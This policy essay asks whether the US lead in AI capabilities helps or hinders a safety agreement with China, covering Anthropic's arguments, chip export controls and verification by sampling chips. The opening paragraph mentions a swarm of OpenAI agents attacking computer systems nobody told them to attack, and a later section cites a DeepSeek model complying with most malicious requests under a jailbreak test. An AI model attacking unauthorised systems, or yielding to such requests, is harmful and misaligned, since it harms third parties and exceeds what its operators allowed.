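It is hard to tell from the timing of the talks whether a change in the lead makes governments more willing to negotiate. Anthropic's Mythos Preview widened the American lead in April, Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed it in July, and by late November analysts were warning that it might widen again. The two governments agreed on something new about AI in May, September and November. Both also had growing reasons to worry about the technology itself, including an incident this summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack.

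### Would a bigger lead make a deal easier?

Anthropic argues in a May 2026 paper that the prospects for productive safety talks with China "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It says that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. In its view, a large lead would relieve that pressure and give Washington more influence over how China develops AI.

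The paper supports its concern about a close race with evidence that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test using a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. This evidence shows why Washington might want to influence Chinese developers, but not that a larger lead would let it do so.

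Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related argument in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He said the United States could use part of a two-year lead for safety, whereas an even race would leave it with no good options. This is a reasonable account of what a country with a lead could do, but its government might not choose to do it. Trump responded to calls for a slowdown in September by saying that he wanted to keep the lead.

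Anthropic's argument also depends on how China responds. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not accept an agreement to slow AI that leaves China permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Anthropic expects a large lead to give Washington similar leverage, but the measures it recommends would tighten chip controls and offer Beijing nothing on chips. China has leverage too, as it showed by restricting rare earths, so a trade threat could end in another truce instead of an AI agreement.

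The nuclear arms race offers some support to both sides. In 1963, when the United States had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, the two countries set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. The following January, President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviets, who would have been stuck with the smaller force, rejected it. The two countries first limited their missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had caught up in numbers. Satellites had also made missiles easier to count by then, so parity may not have been the only reason. Still, this history suggests that a leader can get its rival to agree to communication channels and some useful rules much more easily than to a freeze.

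### What Amodei's plan would do to the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei treats the American lead as something to protect. He proposes that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He stresses that compliance would be hard to verify in the last step. He says this kind of pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI".

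In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) praises the new incident channel and calls for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejects a pause in AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Under this approach, China would have to accept limits on its AI while still facing American limits on its access to chips.

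Whether the United States could slow down without China depends on how much time it wants to gain. In his November essay, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If the United States is seven to 11 months ahead, it could wait that long once and keep most of its lead. But in his September essay, Amodei says that an extra year or two before models become critically powerful would greatly reduce the risk. If the United States reached that level a year late and China kept its present pace, China would get there one to five months earlier. China would probably slow down too, because it learns so much from American models, but nobody knows by how much. A delay as long as Amodei hopes for would therefore require either China's cooperation or a much larger lead.

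The think tank article *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes the opposite case, that the United States can slow down because its lead is so large. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is having nine times China's compute, rather than a few months' head start in research. Like Heim, Parrack expects more compute to mean more AI workers. Parrack also writes that the argument could fail if China pools its chips when American companies can't, if export controls break down, or if the United States loses its lead by accident.

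If Parrack is right, the kind of lead a government believes in affects which agreements it will accept. Officials who value a lead in time will resist slower training, because a slowdown uses up the months they are ahead. Those who value a lead in quantity can accept a slowdown more easily, since American data centers would still hold several times as many chips as Chinese ones. But they have more reason to resist chip sales or an equal cap on compute. This helps explain how Amodei can support both slower development and strict export controls. Resistance to chip sales also makes a deal difficult, because more chips may be the American concession China would value most.

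Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States in AI (Chhabra, 2025). Senators who accept this argument will find it hard to support sending China more chips as part of a safety agreement, even a good one.

### One race or several?

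Colin Kahl (a senior Pentagon official under Biden), Alvin Graylin (a technology executive) and Johannes Späth (a researcher) dispute the idea that the United States and China are in a single AI race. If the two countries compete in many areas, such as models, factories, energy and the use of AI by businesses and armies, each can be ahead in some and behind in others. Neither may then have an overall lead to give up in an agreement.

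In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes this criticism in reply to Amodei. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities count, how large the lead must be and how long it has to last. He also asks how a small advantage in models becomes military dominance, and how China would react if the United States came close to it. He doubts that the United States could be sure of controlling an AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

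The best reply is that the race to automate AI research could be decisive, because the country that won it might then also pull ahead in chips, weapons and manufacturing. That would depend on the country keeping its discoveries secret.

Anthropic and its critics are closer than they first appear. Anthropic says that "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and its paper describes four areas of competition: the intelligence of models, their use at home, their spread abroad, and political stability during economic change. It considers the intelligence of models the most important. The disagreement is mostly about how far an advantage in models carries over to the other areas. If it carries over only partly, the two countries have more room to bargain, because each can make concessions where it is strong in return for something it lacks.

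### How chips could make a limit verifiable

The concentrated chip supply that helps Washington withhold chips could also help inspectors check an agreement. Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, has proposed a treaty system that would use it this way. An international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would certify countries that properly regulated their most powerful AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only certified countries could import advanced chips, so a country that refused inspection would lose access to new ones.

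Inspectors would first need a list of chips and their locations. Chipmakers could supply much of it, because few companies produce advanced processors and memory. The inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in their memory. A developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could check whether those records explained the saved copies. Inspectors would also monitor the chip supply to prevent anyone from building up a large unrecorded stock.

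Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If they chose chips at random, and every chip used in a banned run held evidence of it, their chance of finding the run would be:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips used in the banned run)^number of chips checked

Suppose China declared 2.8 million chips and secretly used 100,000 of them for a banned run. Inspectors would need to check 83 chips to have a 95 percent chance of discovering the run. If it used 10,000 chips, they would need to check about 840. These illustrative figures assume that nobody could tamper with the saved copies.

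Smuggling threatens this system because inspectors can't sample a chip that isn't on their list. Epoch AI's lowest plausible estimate of smuggled chips in China, the equivalent of 290,000 H100s, is nearly three times the 100,000 chips in the example. But these chips are scattered, and running 100,000 H100s in one place would require more than 125 megawatts of power, not counting cooling. Inspectors might notice that much power use even if they had never recorded the chips.

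Denying chips to China makes them harder to count. A licensed sale leaves a record of the buyer, but a ban gives smugglers a reason to hide the chip. The November rule may partly offset this. Tang reports that it requires foreign data centers serving Chinese companies to identify who uses their chips. Washington wants that information to enforce its export controls, but treaty inspectors would need much the same records.

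China makes its advanced processors and memory in a small number of factories, so inspectors could count domestic chips too if Beijing let them in. But a country that can make its own chips has less to lose from an import ban, the main penalty in Belfield's plan. Beijing has already restricted purchases of H200s that Washington had approved, so the promise of foreign chips may not be enough to bring it into an agreement.

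The plan would also require Washington to sell advanced chips to China if the agency certified Chinese regulation, even though those sales would reduce the American lead. American developers would need certification as well. A government trying to keep as large a lead as possible would find both conditions hard to accept. The belief in a lasting lead therefore makes it harder to use the chip supply for inspection, even though inspection and denial depend on the same few suppliers.

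The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that governance of such dangerous technology must extend beyond an alliance of democracies. It proposes a United Nations process to develop verification that would work between rivals who don't trust each other. This process would include the countries with the most to fear from AI accidents, but the United States and China, which have most of the chips, would still need to agree.

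The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank known mainly for its work on nuclear deterrence, doubts that China would keep an agreement. Verification would only partly solve this problem, because inspectors can discover cheating without being able to stop it. But a lead gives the United States some protection. If the United States stopped advancing and took three months to discover that China had not, a lead of seven to 11 months would still be four to eight months. In this respect, a country with a lead can take more risk on an agreement than a country in an even race.

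### Other reasons for the lack of an agreement

Distrust is part of the explanation, and it would exist even if the two countries were equal. But distrust usually leads governments to argue over inspections and penalties, and accounts of the 2026 summits do not suggest that the US and China had reached those questions. Distrust also cannot easily explain why Trump opposes strong rules for American companies, which the US government can inspect without China's permission.

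Domestic politics limits what Trump could offer China. Tang reports that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China, tracking the chips, and making allies match American limits on chipmaking equipment. If Trump promised China more chips in return for limits on AI, many of these senators would oppose him. They want to preserve the American lead, so their opposition is largely another way that belief in the lead affects diplomacy.

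Companies have different commercial interests in a US-China agreement. Chip companies want access to Chinese customers, so they could benefit from an agreement that allowed more sales. AI developers gain from restrictions on their Chinese competitors, but the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all publicly supported slower development. These interests probably affect what kind of agreement is possible more than they explain why there isn't one.

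The strongest rival explanation is that the American president does not think AI is very dangerous. Trump said in September that people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". A government that expects no disaster sees little benefit in preventing one, so even a small loss of its lead can seem unacceptable. Disbelief in the danger and belief in the lead therefore reinforce each other, and the events of 2026 do not show which matters more. The response to a serious AI accident might. If Washington then proposed joint limits on training, disbelief in the danger was probably the main obstacle, but if it still refused anything that narrowed the gap, the main obstacle was probably belief in the lead.
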